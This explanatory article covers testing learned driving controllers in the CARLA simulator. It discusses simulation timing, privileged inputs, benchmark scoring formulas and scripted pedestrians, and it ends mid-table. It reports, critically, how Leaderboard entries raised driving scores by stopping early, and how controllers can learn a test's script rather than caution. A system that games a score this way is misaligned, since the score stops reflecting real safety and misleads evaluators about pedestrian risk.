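# Testing learned driving controllers in CARLA: what simulated pedestrian collisions show about real safety

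## The CARLA simulator and the controllers tested in it

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, first released in 2017 and built on the Unreal game engine. Researchers use it to test driving software, much of which consists of learned controllers, in which a model trained on data or by trial and error controls some or all of the steering, throttle and braking. In a simple test, the ego vehicle (the car that the controller drives) travels along a virtual street at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars. If the controller does not brake in time, the car hits the pedestrian and the simulator logs a collision.

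A contact in the log shows only that this controller, in this version of the simulator, failed to avoid this pedestrian. Neither a contact nor a clean run shows whether the same software in a real car would have hit a real person. Five contacts in a hundred runs do not amount to a 5% chance of hitting the next person who steps off a kerb, since the designer of the test chose how often pedestrians step out, how fast they walk and how close the car is when they do. A contact is also not an injury. In the original version, as Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues explained in *CARLA* (2017), the simulator deletes a struck pedestrian and puts a new one somewhere else after a short interval.

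Dosovitskiy and colleagues built the simulator because of the cost and danger of working with physical cars. Even a single robotic car takes a good deal of money and staff to equip and run, and one car will never meet enough rare events to train or check a driving system. They also wanted to simulate situations too hazardous to stage physically, such as a child running onto the road ahead of the car. The same hazard makes the simulation hard to check, because nobody can repeat the scene with a real child. Any check has to use a substitute, such as a dummy on a test track or the records of past crashes.

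Two non-profit organisations, the Embodied AI Foundation and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, develop and maintain CARLA, according to its project page. The current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8, according to CARLA's documentation. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to that release on 17 November 2026. Older versions remain in use. When the developers moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 with CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024), they expected the Unreal Engine 4.26 branch to continue alongside it for the foreseeable future. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced a further version on that older branch, which includes wheelchair users among its pedestrians. A collision count needs to be reported with the CARLA version used, because the branches differ in rendering and available objects, and a controller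 that drives from camera images therefore receives different images in each.

### One step of the simulation

CARLA consists of a server and one or more clients. According to its introduction for users, the server renders the sensor data, computes the physics and updates the state of the world, while the client, a Python or C++ program, controls the vehicles and other actors. Time advances in discrete steps, and one step of the pedestrian test goes as follows.

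The server holds the current position and speed of every object and uses them to render what each sensor on the ego vehicle would register, such as a camera image in which the pedestrian's leg has just appeared beyond a bumper. The client passes these readings to the controller as an observation. The controller returns an action, which in the 2017 design is three numbers, one each for steering, throttle and brake. The client sends the action to the server, which applies it to a physical model of the car, moves the pedestrian and the traffic forward by one time step, and records any collision. The cycle then repeats. At ten steps per second, a car moving at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres between observations.

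The controller also gets directions. In the 2017 experiments, a route planner gave it a command to turn left, turn right or go straight at each intersection, but no path to follow. These commands contained no information about pedestrians, so the controller alone determined when to brake.

The CARLA server can run in asynchronous or synchronous mode. In asynchronous mode, it runs without waiting for the client, and an action takes effect whenever it arrives. In synchronous mode, the server computes one step and then halts until the client signals it to continue. According to CARLA's release history, synchronous mode returned in version 0.9.4, in March 2019. This mode suits research because a controller gets the same number of observations per simulated second on a slow computer as on a fast one. But it also means that simulated pedestrians stop moving while the controller computes.

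As a rough example, suppose a controller needs half a second to produce each action, a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. From 40 km/h, the car needs 7.7 metres to stop once the brakes are on. In synchronous mode the half second adds no stopping distance, and even with one step of delay the car stops after 8.8 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. On a road, the car running the same software would travel 5.6 metres before the brakes came on and would hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h.

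A test designer can add the delay artificially, but it is not clear how many do. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones. They count timing among the properties that can differ, but found only two studies that model the timing of the computing hardware to narrow the difference.

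### What the controller receives

The first version of CARLA offered ordinary colour cameras and two "pseudo-sensors", one that gives the true distance to every point in the image and one that labels every pixel with one of twelve classes, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. Current versions add lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and other instruments. The simulator can also provide data that no instrument on a car could measure directly, which researchers call privileged information. This includes the exact location and bounding box of every moving object and, since version 0.9.13 (November 2021), the three-dimensional skeletons of pedestrians.

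A controller that receives the pedestrian's coordinates from the simulator is unaffected by darkness, rain on the lens or dark clothing, and it may receive them while the pedestrian is still hidden behind a van. If the car hits the pedestrian anyway, the fault lies in the planning or the braking. If the car stops, the test shows that the controller reacts well when given people's exact positions, but not whether it could work out those positions from a camera, which is a large part of the problem on a real street.

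Privileged information has good uses. Dosovitskiy and colleagues provided the pseudo-sensors for experiments that control for the role of perception. A researcher can run the same encounters once with camera images and once with ground truth, and attribute the difference in contacts to perception. Developers also use privileged information in training, where a program that has full access to the world state can act as the expert driver and a camera-based model learns to copy it. This does not invalidate the later test, because only the information the controller receives during the test matters.

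Many set-ups fall in between. The 2017 modular controller, for example, found lanes and obstacles in camera images, but it also used the vehicle's position, orientation and speed, which CARLA reports directly. A real car has to estimate its position, with errors that grow between tall buildings or in a tunnel. CARLA therefore tests how well such a controller interprets images, but makes locating the vehicle much easier than it is on a real road.

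### Three families of controller

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested three kinds of controller in the first CARLA experiments, and most later ones descend from them or combine them.

A modular pipeline splits driving into perception, planning and control. In the 2017 version, a neural network sorted the pixels of each image into five categories, one of which was "dynamic object", and the software used these to draw a mask over anything the car should not hit. Hand-written rules then chose among five states: follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the intersection, or stop for a hazard. A conventional feedback controller set the steering, throttle and brake, with a target speed of 20 km/h. Only perception was learned, from 2,500 labelled images for the pixel network and 500 for a second network that recognised intersections. The practical advantage of this design is that, after a collision,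 an engineer can check the mask for the relevant frames to see whether the software missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and failed to stop.

Imitation learning replaces most of that chain with one network that copies an expert. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, set out the version that the CARLA team used. The training data consist of observations oᵢ, commands cᵢ such as "turn right at the next intersection", and the actions aᵢ that the expert took. Training looks for the network parameters θ that minimise

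Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

where F is the network and ℓ is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. The commands are there because an image of an intersection does not determine which way the expert will turn. Collisions appear nowhere in the formula. An error of a given size in braking costs the same in front of a pedestrian as on an empty road, and frames with a pedestrian close ahead may be a small part of the roughly 14 hours of driving that the CARLA team recorded.

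Another weakness of the method is drift. An expert rarely strays from the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and a small error can carry the car into situations that were not in the training data. Codevilla and colleagues dealt with this by disturbing the steering while a human drove, then training the network on the driver's corrections but not on the disturbances. They tested the approach in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale truck.

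Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The 2017 reward had five terms. It rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. A collision also ended the training episode. The objective therefore included a penalty for hitting a pedestrian, but it was weighed against progress, using a weight the designer chose. This kind of training needs a simulator because the controller learns about collisions by having them. It also needs a lot of driving. The 2017 controller trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of continuous driving, and its developers considered this little. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, reports 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight graphics processors,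 for agents that learn by driving among copies of themselves on CARLA's maps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenGigaflow simulates the behaviour of road users, while CARLA's server also has to render images.

All three of the 2017 controllers were trained in one virtual town and tested in another. This can expose a controller that has memorised the streets, but not one that has adapted to the simulator's physics or to the way its pedestrians walk, which are the same in both towns.

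Most current models are end-to-end, meaning a single network turns sensor data into a driving decision, and some also process language. In January, NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1, a model with 10 billion parameters that takes in video and outputs a planned path with a written trace of its reasoning. NVIDIA intends it as a teacher for smaller models, not as software to run in a car. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only model with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on one machine with eight processors. The lab reports that it beats Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim. Both accounts come from the developers. CARLA's documentation now covers running a later model in the NVIDIA series, Alpamayo 2 Super, inside the simulator. With models this large, it matters more whether the simulator pauses until the model responds.

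### Closed loops, exposure and the reality gap

A CARLA run is a closed-loop test because the controller's actions change what it senses next. An open-loop test compares the controller's outputs with recorded driving, and those outputs have no effect on what follows. If the human driver in a recording brakes for a pedestrian, a controller that would have braked half a second late shows a moderate error over a few frames, but the recorded car still slows because the human braked. In a closed-loop test, the car keeps moving during the delay, so the pedestrian is closer and the controller's next decision is harder. Only the closed-loop test can end in a collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues note from earlier experiments that the two kinds of test can also point to different inputs as causes of failure.

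A closed-loop test needs a scenario, which describes the road, the conditions, the other road users and how they move. Calculating a collision rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the amount of driving or the number of encounters. If a controller drives 200 km, meets 50 pedestrians who step out and hits four of them, its simulated collision rate is 2 per 100 km, or 8 per 100 encounters. Putting twice as many such pedestrians on the same roads would roughly double the rate per kilometre but leave the rate per encounter about the same, with no change in the controller. A simulated rate per kilometre therefore depends heavily on how many pedestrians the designers put on the streets and how carelessly those pedestrians behave. The CARLA Leaderboard, the project's public benchmark, combines collisions with other infractions in a score.

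Even when a test has a clear scenario and a stated exposure, the controller's actions affect its next inputs through models of the road, the sensors and the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between a simulated execution and the corresponding real one. They divide a test set-up into six components, and the pedestrian test can go wrong in any of them.

| Component | How a difference could change the result of the pedestrian test |
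|---|---|
| Scenario | The virtual road is dry and evenly lit; the real one has glare and worn markings |
| Actors | The virtual pedestrian keeps walking; a real one might stop, jump back or run |
| Perception | The rendered figure is easier, or harder, to detect than a person on camera |
| Localization | The simulator supplies an exact position; a real car estimates it |
| Actuation | The virtual brakes act sooner or more strongly than real ones |
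| Computing hardware and control software | The simulator waits for the controller; the road does not |

If the simulator is easier than reality, a controller may pass in simulation and fail on the road, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. If the simulator produces failures that do not recur in reality, the result is a false alarm, and engineers spend their time on faults in the simulator. False confidence is worse for pedestrians, but a team that has investigated several false alarms may also begin to dismiss simulated collisions that could happen on the road.

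The two kinds of error do not reliably cancel out. A simulator with weak brakes and easily visible pedestrians might produce a realistic number of collisions for one controller but a badly wrong number for another that detects pedestrians better but brakes later. Agreement on the total number of collisions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on individual encounters.

Research on the gap between simulated and physical tests seldom reports collisions. Of the 235 studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception and 96 compare driving behaviour or trajectories, but only 26 report a collision or crash rate. CARLA is the simulator they name most often, with 45 using it. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a closer match in one component does not by itself establish that a simulated test and a physical one would lead to the same verdict. For example, a more lifelike image of a pedestrian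 may help a controller's cameras without showing whether the car would have stopped.

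## Benchmark routes and how collisions become a score

### The 2017 experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published CARLA's first collision rates along with the simulator. They tested a modular pipeline, an imitation learner and a reinforcement learner on four tasks of increasing difficulty. In the first three, the car drove on empty streets, first to a point straight ahead, then to a point one turn away, then to any point in town. The fourth task repeated the third with other cars and pedestrians present. The controllers drove in both the training town and a new one, under a set of four weather conditions used in training and a set of two new ones. Each combination of task, town and weather set had 25 episodes.

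An episode succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. The controllers could ignore speed limits and traffic lights, and a collision did not end an episode or make it a failure. The simulator logged collisions separately and counted any contact with a pedestrian, however light. For the task with traffic, the table gives the average distance between pedestrian collisions, then the share of episodes finished.

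| Condition | Modular pipeline | Imitation learner | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weathers | 18.9 km; 77% | 6.35 km; 83% | 17.8 km; 7% |
| New town | 1.40 km; 24% | 1.88 km; 38% | 2.55 km; 2% |
| New weathers | 20.4 km; 89% | 11.2 km; 82% | 20.6 km; 2% |
| New town and new weathers | 1.46 km; 44% | 1.41 km; 42% | 2.99 km; 4% |

Measured by distance driven per pedestrian collision, the reinforcement learner did best in three of the four conditions, but it almost never reached its destination. In the training town, it hit a static object, such as a pole or a building, every 420 metres on average and another car every 580 metres, so its low rate of pedestrian collisions did not reflect competent driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for hitting pedestrians during training could explain the low rate. Where the car drove may also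 matter, because a car that keeps running into poles probably covers less of its distance at busy crossings. CARLA's pedestrians also try to avoid vehicles.

Changing the town had a far larger effect than changing the weather. For the modular pipeline, the distance between pedestrian collisions fell by a factor of more than 13 in the new town, while new weather alone made no real difference. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the general drop in performance to the new town's unfamiliar textures and 3D models, since the controllers had trained in several weathers but only one town. Crowding may also explain some of the rise in collisions. The new town has 1.4 km of road and the training town has 2.9 km, so the same number of pedestrians would make its streets about twice as crowded.

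These distances also rest on few collisions. Under new weathers, the imitation learner drove more than 57 km without straying onto the sidewalk and hit a pedestrian every 11.2 km, or about five in all. The total distance driven is a little unclear. Twenty-five episodes with an average route of 770 metres come to only 19 km, and a success rate of 77% is impossible with 25 episodes, so the published figures probably pool more episodes than the description suggests.

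### From distances to a driving score

A success rate that ignores collisions is of limited use for judging safety. In 2019, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues introduced a stricter benchmark, NoCrash, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. It tests controllers in empty, regular and dense traffic, and an episode succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without a collision above a set force. Because the first such collision ends the episode, the success rate cannot distinguish a controller that would have hit one pedestrian from one that would have hit five.

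On the CARLA Leaderboard, the car drives on after a collision and the score falls. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* define the driving score for route i as

Driving scoreᵢ = Rᵢ × Pᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the percentage of the route completed and Pᵢ is an infraction penalty that starts at 1. The final score is the average over all routes. In version 1.0, each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, so that

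Pᵢ = ∏ⱼ pⱼ^(nⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ is the factor for that type. For a pedestrian collision the factor was 0.50. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept this formula and this factor, and added penalties for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, and getting stuck in a scenario for more than four minutes.

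Version 2.0 was also much harder to drive. It introduced 38 types of scenario, such as construction sites that force the car into the oncoming lane. Its 20 public validation routes average 12.39 km and contain around 100 scenarios each. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) points out that a score from version 1.0 therefore has no direct equivalent in version 2.0, even though both use the same formula.

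Since March 2025, the Leaderboard has used a different penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* give it as

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼnⱼ),

where cⱼ is a coefficient for each type of infraction. A smaller factor was worse under the old formula, whereas a larger coefficient is worse under the new one.

| Infraction | Factor in 1.0 and 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score for a full route with one such infraction, old and new |
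|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50 and 50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 60 and 59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 65 and 63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 70 and 71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80 and 80 |

The penalty for a single infraction hardly changed, as the last column shows, but the versions differ when infractions accumulate. A controller that finishes a route but hits four pedestrians scores 100 × 0.5⁴ = 6.25 under the old formula and 100 / (1 + 4) = 20 under the new one.

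Under either formula, a reader cannot tell from the score how many people the car hit. Under version 2.1, a car that hits one pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 100 × ½ = 50. A car that finishes after running four stop signs also scores 50, as does one that drives perfectly for half the route and then stops permanently (50 × 1 = 50). The points lost for hitting a pedestrian also depend on the car's other infractions. A first collision with a pedestrian takes 50 points from an otherwise perfect run, but only about 9 from a full run in which the car has already hit two vehicles and run a red light.

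Collisions can also reduce a score indirectly. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that they often lead to timeouts and blocked routes, which lower route completion. A low score might therefore come from one early crash that left the car stuck, or from a long drive with many infractions.

### Why stopping early paid off

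Under the old formula, a controller could raise its score by giving up. Suppose it hits four pedestrians per full route, spread evenly along the way. After a share x of the route, it has hit 4x pedestrians, and its score is

S(x) = 100 · x · 0.5^(4x).

Under the old formula, driving further raises x, the fraction of the route completed, but shrinks the penalty term. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 1 / (4 ln 2), or about 0.36, so the best strategy is to stop after about 36% of the route. Under the new formula, the score is 100x / (1 + 4x), which keeps rising until the end of the route.

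| Share of route driven | Pedestrians hit | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 36% | 1.4 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 3 | 9.4 | 18.8 |
| 100% | 4 | 6.25 | 20 |

More generally, a controller that hits k pedestrians per full route scored highest under the old formula by stopping after a fraction 1 / (k ln 2) of the route, which is less than the full route when k exceeds 1.44. On routes of 10 km or more with a hundred scenarios each, a controller could easily collect that many penalties from infractions of all kinds.

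In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated how far their controller, TransFuser++, should drive before stopping to get the highest driving score. They estimated that its infractions multiplied the penalty factor by 0.43 for each kilometre driven, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km on a route of about 10.3 km. To allow for error in the estimate, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km. On the validation routes, stopping early raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10, while the share of the route completed fell from 69% to 11%. They acknowledge that the gain did not reflect better driving.

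They also found that none of the good entries on the version 2.0 test server completed more than 18.1% of the route distance, and inferred that all of them stopped early, whether by design or in effect. The best of these won the 2024 challenge for controllers without a detailed map. It scored 6.9 out of 100, according to MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* Rankings at this level partly measured how well each team chose when to stop.

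The organisers changed the formula for this reason in version 2.1. They explained that participants had begun looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software, which went against "the spirit of the leaderboard". The routes and scenarios stayed the same, but the organisers advise against comparing scores from the two versions. Under the new formula, each further collision lowers the score by less than the one before, because the weighted sum of infractions is in the denominator. The organisers describe the new penalty as linear, but only that sum is linear.

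Under the new formula, the same controller can score higher on a run in which it hits more pedestrians. In the example above, driving the second half of the route means hitting two more people, yet the score rises from 16.7 to 20. This makes sense for a competition whose aim is to complete routes, but it is a drawback for anyone using the score to judge pedestrian safety.

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed another remedy, which multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometre. If the infraction rate is steady, this score grows in proportion to the distance driven, so stopping early lowers it. The score is also closer to a collision rate, although it still combines pedestrian collisions with red-light violations.

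### Short routes

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces long routes with 220 short ones of about 150 metres, each built around a single scenario. It covers 44 types of scenario, with five routes for each in different towns and weather. The paper's main objection to long routes is that their scores are noisy. A controller that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two, so a little bad luck can hide a real difference between controllers. Short routes also show which kind of scenario caused a failure.

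Bench2Drive reports the driving score alongside a success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction, so a single contact with a pedestrian fails the route. The benchmark also groups scenarios by skill. The emergency-braking group includes pedestrians who step out from between parked cars, as well as vehicles that brake hard, cut in or run red lights. TransFuser++ passed 83% of the routes in this group in tests by Zimmerlin and colleagues, but that figure doesn't show how many of the failures involved a pedestrian.

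Pedestrians have little weight in the overall result. Only three of the 44 scenario types, covering 15 of the 220 routes, have a pedestrian in their name, though a few others may also put someone in the road. With the old factor of 0.50, a controller that drove 205 routes perfectly and hit one pedestrian on each of those 15 before finishing would get a driving score of 96.6 and a success rate of 93%. A reader who saw only those two numbers would think it drove excellently. HABIT, a CARLA benchmark built around pedestrians, would be a better test for this fault.

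Not every benchmark that reports a "driving score" adopted the change to the Leaderboard formula. *BLUE* (2026) still defines the score with the multiplicative penalty for both Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of one to two kilometres. *BLUE* points out that more infractions can accumulate on the longer routes, which shrinks the product further. Reports of a driving score therefore need to include the benchmark name, the formula version and the route length.

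### Which contacts count

In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues counted any contact with a pedestrian, and the published Leaderboard criteria list pedestrian collisions without any condition about fault. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a failure in which their controller hit another vehicle while turning through dense traffic and stopped, and a pedestrian then walked into the stationary car. Under a rule that counts every contact, this adds one to the pedestrian total, the same as running someone down at speed.

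In another of their examples, the controller was clearly at fault. At night, a pedestrian stood in the road after a turn, barely visible until the headlights reached them a few frames before the impact. The rule-based expert that produced the training data would have braked earlier, because the simulator gave it the pedestrian's position. The learned controller therefore had no examples of braking so late, and Zimmerlin and colleagues think this is why it did not react.

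NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real driving, counts only collisions that it classes as at fault. The controller plans a path from the first frame, and the software simulates the car along that path for four seconds while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. Other road users cannot react to the car, so some collisions would be unfair to hold against it. If the controller brakes sooner than the human driver did, for example, a recorded car behind may drive straight through it. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, count a collision as at fault in three cases:

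- the car hits something stationary;
- the front of the car hits any road user or object;
- the side of the car is hit while the car is in an intersection or across several lanes.

An at-fault collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle sets this part of the score to zero. The rest of the score is multiplied by this part, so the whole scene scores zero. On the CARLA Leaderboard, the same collision halves the score.

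The NAVSIM rule is easy to apply automatically, but it depends on geometry rather than on whether the collision was avoidable. If a pedestrian runs out a metre ahead of the bumper and the front of the car hits them, the collision counts even though no braking could have prevented it. If a pedestrian stumbles into the side of a car that is passing too close and too fast in its own lane, the collision does not count, even though a careful driver would have slowed down. Counting all contacts includes some that nobody could have avoided, while counting only at-fault contacts misses some that a better controller would have avoided. Reporting both counts with the speed at impact would be much more informative than reporting either count alone.

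### Recent scores

TransFuser v6, a successor to TransFuser++ that combines cameras, lidar and radar, has the highest Bench2Drive score considered here. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, December 2025) reported that it achieved a driving score of 95.2 and a success rate of 86.8%. The best earlier driving score in that comparison was 86.8, for HiP-AD, a camera-only model. Models that also process language have mostly scored lower. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from September 2026, lists driving scores of 78.84 for AutoVLA, 78.04 for MindDrive and 77.74 for ORION.

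The controller's driving score was 95, but its success rate implies that about 29 of the 220 routes were unfinished or included an infraction. Since successful routes score 100, the failed ones averaged about 64, roughly what a completed route scores after one collision with a vehicle or a static object. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the controller is less robust than its driving score suggests.

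Scores for the same controllers on longer routes show this clearly. The figures below come from Nguyen and colleagues and use the multiplicative penalty.

| Controller | Bench2Drive (about 150 m) | Longest6 v2 (1–2 km) | Town13 validation (12.39 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 7 | not reported |
| TransFuser++ | 83.5 | 23 | 1.08 |
| TransFuser v6 | 95.2 | 62 | 3.52 |
| PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert with privileged information | 97.0 | 73 | 36.30 |

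Part of the fall is due to route length alone. A route of 12.39 km contains about 83 stretches of 150 metres, and 0.952 to the power of 83 is 0.017, which would be a score of 1.7. This calculation is crude, because the towns and traffic differ and TransFuser v6 completed only 40% of the long routes on average, but it shows that driving of similar quality could score 95.2 on short routes and 3.52 on long ones. Some of the remaining fall comes from unfamiliarity, because the learned controllers in these tests had trained in all the Bench2Drive towns but not in Town13. When Nguyen and colleagues added Town13 to the training data, TransFuser v6's score rose to 5.28.

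Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists 5.07 as the best driving score under the version 2.1 formula as of March 2026. A fine-tuned model called VLAAD-MIL achieved it, driving 104 km, or 42% of the total route distance, with 1.61 collisions per kilometre. The TransFuser++ baseline scored 4.44, with 1.65 collisions per kilometre over 98 km. These results are for the public validation routes, not the secret test routes that decide the official ranking, and an aggregator is weaker evidence than the original paper. If the figures are right, the higher-scoring model had slightly more collisions in total, about 168 against 161, because it drove further.

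That page does not separate collisions with pedestrians from those with vehicles and static objects, a common omission. The Leaderboard software records pedestrian collisions under their own heading for every route and reports each type of infraction per kilometre at the end, so the omission is not technically necessary. Nguyen and colleagues chart pedestrian collisions per 100 km separately as they change their training method step by step. Infractions generally fell with each change, though the car left its route more often.

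Zimmerlin and colleagues report the most informative separate result for pedestrians. Their expert driver normally slowed down for a pedestrian who was about to step out, even one still hidden behind a parked vehicle. They adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian in plain view. Controllers trained on the adjusted expert hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, probably because the pedestrian was now visible when the expert braked. The expert's own pedestrian collision rate did not change.

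Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea by hiding from the expert any road user that the learner's cameras could not see, and by making the expert slow down at night and in heavy rain. This raised the driving score of TransFuser++ by 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 but by only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive uses shorter routes, so an improvement that is large over a longer drive can have little effect on its scores.

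### Can recorded driving predict these results?

Closed-loop tests are slow and need a simulator, so researchers would like to predict the results from errors on recorded driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared driving models' errors on recorded data with how well the same models drove in CARLA. The two were not necessarily correlated, and models with the same average error could drive very differently. One reason is that an average error, like the imitation learner's training loss, gives a mistake in front of a pedestrian no more weight than the same mistake on an empty road. Choosing the validation data and error measure carefully improved the correlation.

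Bench2Drive provides a more recent comparison. Jia and colleagues measured the average distance between planned and recorded positions over two seconds, then ran the same models in closed loop. The table combines the position errors from that study with revised closed-loop scores from later papers. The scores for TCP-traj come from *CLEAR* (2026), and the rest come from Zimmerlin and colleagues.

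| Model | Open-loop error | Driving score | Emergency-braking routes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 | 22% |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 | 19% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 62.4 | 36% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 | 49% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 | 52% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 | 0% |

AD-MLP has no cameras and extrapolates from the car's own recent motion. Its large error is a correct sign that it is unfit to drive. Among the other five models, a smaller error does not predict better driving. TCP-traj has nearly twice the error of VAD but passes more than twice as many emergency-braking routes. Jia and colleagues conclude that open-loop error can show whether training has worked at all, but cannot rank models that fit the data reasonably well.

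The comparison covers only a few models, and the three with the better driving scores had also learned from an expert's internal features, which may have improved their driving without reducing their error. Jia and colleagues had originally cited UniAD as an example because it had a smaller error than VAD but a lower driving score. In the revised results, UniAD scores higher than VAD. The contrast between TCP-traj and VAD remains in the revised results and supports the same conclusion.

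The choice of recordings matters too. On nuScenes, a widely used set of real driving data, a model much like AD-MLP had achieved errors similar to those of complex models with cameras. Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the nuScenes validation set, where about 75% of frames only require the car to keep going straight. A controller can do well on such data without detecting pedestrians.

NAVSIM keeps the recordings but scores the planned path for collisions, progress and comfort instead of its distance from the human driver's path. Its developers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, along with scenes where annotation errors made the human driver score badly. To check the measure, Dauner and colleagues compared about 150 planners' scores on the first frame of a scene with their results in a 15-second closed-loop simulation. The planners ranged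 from simple constant-speed rules to trained networks. The main NAVSIM paper reports that its score agreed with closed-loop results better than distance errors did. The simulator, nuPlan, supplies the positions of other road users, so the agreement was shown only for planning, not perception.

Nguyen and colleagues used such benchmarks to test whether training data from CARLA helps with real recordings. Adding it raised the score of one of their models from 85.4 to 86.4 on the first version of NAVSIM and from 28.3 to 31.4 on the second. They took only perception labels from CARLA, such as the positions of objects in the images, because their simulated expert drives differently from people. The gains are therefore modest evidence that simulated images can help a model interpret real ones. Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work whether the same data improves closed-loop driving in the real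 world.

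## Tests built around pedestrians

Most benchmark scores give little weight to pedestrians, so some researchers build tests in which pedestrians are the main hazard. The results depend on how the simulated people behave, especially whether they watch for the car.

### How CARLA's pedestrians move

Some pedestrians in CARLA wander around town, while others follow a script written for a particular test. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave each town in the 2017 version a map to guide the wanderers. The map weights each location to favour sidewalks and marked crossings but allows people to cross the road anywhere. Wanderers also avoid one another and try to avoid vehicles.

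Current versions keep this basic design and add more settings. According to CARLA's *Generate Pedestrian Navigation*, pedestrians walk freely on sidewalks, use crosswalks as a second option, and stay off grass unless the user allows a percentage of them onto it. The cross factor sets the probability that a pedestrian may cross roads. CARLA's *WalkerController.h*, part of the 2026 code, supports a newer mode in which the server steers the pedestrians. In this mode, the simulator decides at random, once for each pedestrian, whether they may cross, and those without permission stay off both roads and crosswalks. The default walking speed is 1.39 m/s, or 5 km/h.

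A collision rate for wandering pedestrians means little without the cross factor. If the factor is zero in the newer mode, no pedestrian is allowed to enter the road, and a controller that cannot detect people would probably hit none as long as it stayed in its lane.

Wandering pedestrians who are allowed to cross roads still check for traffic. In CARLA's *WalkerManager.cpp*, the route of a pedestrian who leaves a sidewalk for the road includes a point where the pedestrian stops, checks for traffic, and waits while any vehicle is near in the direction of the crossing. CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* sets the threshold for "near" at 6.0, presumably in metres. A car at 40 km/h covers 6 metres in about half a second and needs 7.7 metres to stop under hard braking, so a pedestrian who checks only that far can still step in front of a car that cannot stop in time.

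In 2017, the simulator replaced a struck pedestrian with a new one elsewhere. In CARLA's *WalkerNavigation.cpp*, also from 2026, the client passes the positions of all vehicles to the crowd model at each step, then checks whether a vehicle has killed anyone. It marks a struck pedestrian as dead and removes them from the crowd without creating a replacement. Unless the test program adds new people, a controller that hits several pedestrians early in a run has fewer left to hit later.

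A low collision rate with wandering pedestrians is partly due to the pedestrians' own caution. Researchers usually script a pedestrian's movements to test how a controller responds when the pedestrian takes no care.

### Learning the script instead of caution

In a typical scripted crossing, a pedestrian waits beside the route and starts walking when the car under test comes within a set distance. This ensures that the two meet, however long the car took to get there. It also ties the pedestrian's timing to the car's position, which a controller can exploit.

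Suppose the pedestrian starts when the car is 25 metres from the crossing point and walks at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian has 3.5 metres to walk before reaching the two-metre-wide strip of road that the car will pass through. If the car never brakes, whether it hits the pedestrian depends only on its speed.

| Car's speed | Time until the car arrives | Distance the pedestrian has walked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
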